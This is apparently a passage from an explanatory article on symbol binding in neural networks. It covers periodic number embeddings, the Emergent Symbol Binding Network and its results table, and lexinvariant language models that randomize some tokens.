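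For questions that contain the identity, a second head raises the scores of both tokens in the question. The copying head then lowers the score of the one that earlier facts show is the identity. For cancellation, one part of the hidden states represents which tokens belong to the group, and another represents which answers the text has ruled out. When the researchers exchanged only the group membership between two texts, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8 per cent of cases, though they had selected this part of the hidden states by training it to have that effect.

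Associativity was the exception. On questions that could be answered only by using associativity, the model was right 60.2 per cent of the time with 50 facts, 56.5 per cent with 100 and 40 per cent with 200. Models of other sizes that learned the overall task scored between 52 and 88 per cent on these questions. Overall accuracy was nearly perfect despite this weakness because most questions could be answered another way.

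The experiment tested whether a network can use familiar symbols without relying on what they meant before. It didn't test unseen symbols, since all 16 tokens had appeared in training.

### Where fixed symbols hold the answer

If symbols keep their meaning, a transformer tends to learn arithmetic differently. Todd and colleagues point to earlier work on small transformers that add numbers with wraparound, which found that the embeddings become periodic. In the simplest case, they place the numbers around a circle. On a clock with M hours, the number n has the coordinates

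(cos(360° × n/M), sin(360° × n/M)).

The network can then add two numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, which wraps around to 60°, the position of 2.

Adding angles is a general procedure, but it depends on where training has placed each token. If we moved the embedding of 9 to 60°, the network would calculate with it as if it were 2. A new token would have no correct place until training gave it one. Todd and colleagues also cite Zhong and Andreas, who found that such geometric solutions work even if training adjusts only the embeddings and leaves the network's other weights random. In that case, the embeddings contain nearly everything the network has learned about the task.

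The transformer learned its methods for algebra because its training data made stored meanings useless. In ordinary text, however, most words mean much the same from one page to the next, so training also favors storing their meanings in the embeddings. Pretrained language models have periodic number embeddings too. The algebra experiment shows that a transformer can learn methods that don't depend on its input symbols, but we need experiments on a given pretrained model to tell whether it uses them.

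### Keeping the embeddings out of the controller

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network is designed to keep its embeddings from the part that learns the rule. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced it for image-based problems. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a separate recurrent network, the controller, learns to give the answer. The two communicate only through a memory, where each entry pairs an image's vector (the value) with a vector the controller writes (the key).

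Suppose the network receives a star, a moon and the star again:

1. The memory is empty when the star arrives. The controller writes a key, which we can call "first", and the memory stores it with the star's vector.
2. The memory compares the moon with the star by taking the dot product of their vectors. It returns the key "first" with a low confidence value, because the match is poor. The controller writes a new key, "second", which the memory stores with the moon.
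3. The second star matches the first one, so the memory returns "first" with high confidence.

The controller can now identify the pattern as ABA, although it has received only keys and confidence values. A cup, a leaf and the same cup again would have produced nearly the same inputs, so whatever the controller learned from stars and moons also works for cups and leaves. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, call such a design a relational bottleneck, because it passes on only the relations among the inputs.

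Webb and colleagues used 100 images of written characters in four tasks. The network had to judge whether two images were the same, find a pair with the same relation as a given pair, complete a set of three, or continue an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern. In the hardest condition common to all four tasks, they trained the network on five images and tested it on the other 95. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A random encoder is one they left untrained.

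| Task | Guessing | Binding network | Transformer | Binding network, random encoder | Transformer, random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Matching relation | 50 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
| Set of three | 25 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 100.0 | 26.9 |
| Pattern | 25 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 27.5 |

The random encoder is an important control because it can't have learned to give similar vectors to images with the same right answer. The binding network still did about as well with it. The transformer had a single layer and at most a few thousand training problems, so its scores don't show what transformers can do with more data.

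The keys also behaved like roles. In the task with sets of three, the controller wrote almost the same keys for the first three images in training as in the test, although the images were different. ICLR Blog Track's *Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems* (2022) retrained the network and also found that the keys seemed independent of the images.

### What the separation does not explain

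All the results in the table also relied on a normalization step. For each component of the image vectors, it subtracts the average over the images in the problem and divides by their spread. When a problem has only two images and they are identical, every component equals the average, so both vectors become zero. If the images differ, the components in which they differ become about +1 for one image and −1 for the other. Normalization therefore makes "same" and "different" easy to tell apart before the vectors reach the memory, which may be why the transformer also scored 100 per cent.

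Without normalization, the binding network scored about 50 per cent on this task even when tested on familiar images, so it had not learned the task. But it still scored 95.2 per cent on new images in the pattern task without normalization, compared with 38.6 per cent for the transformer, so the separate controller made a large difference there.

The network can still confuse two symbols with similar embeddings because, as in an attention head, a near match in the memory takes some of the weight from the correct key. But the controller can't use the embeddings to predict which answer usually goes with a symbol.

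Producing a new symbol is harder than recognizing it. In *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) had an earlier version of the network draw the missing image in a set of three. When they trained the encoder and decoder on all 100 images beforehand, the network learned the rule from only three of them and completed sets made from the other 97 almost perfectly. When they trained everything together on a few images, the network still chose the right answer from four options but couldn't draw it, because the decoder had never learned to draw the new images. A network with separate output tokens in mOthello can likewise find the right answer but be unable to produce it.

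### The cost of losing word knowledge

The separation also prevents the binding network from learning some useful things. If it receives a single image, the memory is empty and the controller's input is zero whatever the image shows, so the network could never learn to answer "yes" to a triangle and "no" to a square. Webb and colleagues suggest encouraging the separation in training instead of strictly enforcing it, and leave open how much strict separation limits the rules the network can learn.

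The loss is more serious for language, because a lexinvariant model can't store the fact that "coffee" is a drink and has to infer the word's meaning entirely from the text. In one example with the larger vocabulary, a model identified coffee as a drink from a short story, but the researchers had chosen a text that kept repeating simple words. They consider full lexinvariance unsuitable for most practical tasks.

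As a compromise, Huang and colleagues randomized only some of the tokens in each training text. They swapped these tokens for others from the vocabulary instead of using random vectors, because learned embeddings are often longer than random vectors, so the model could recognize the random ones and ignore them. At a randomization rate of 20 per cent, the model was 25 per cent more likely to do better than an ordinary model than to do worse across a collection of language tasks, with the clearest gains on tasks that required retrieving information. But the unchanged tokens keep their learned embeddings and usual meanings, so the model can still rely on associations between them.
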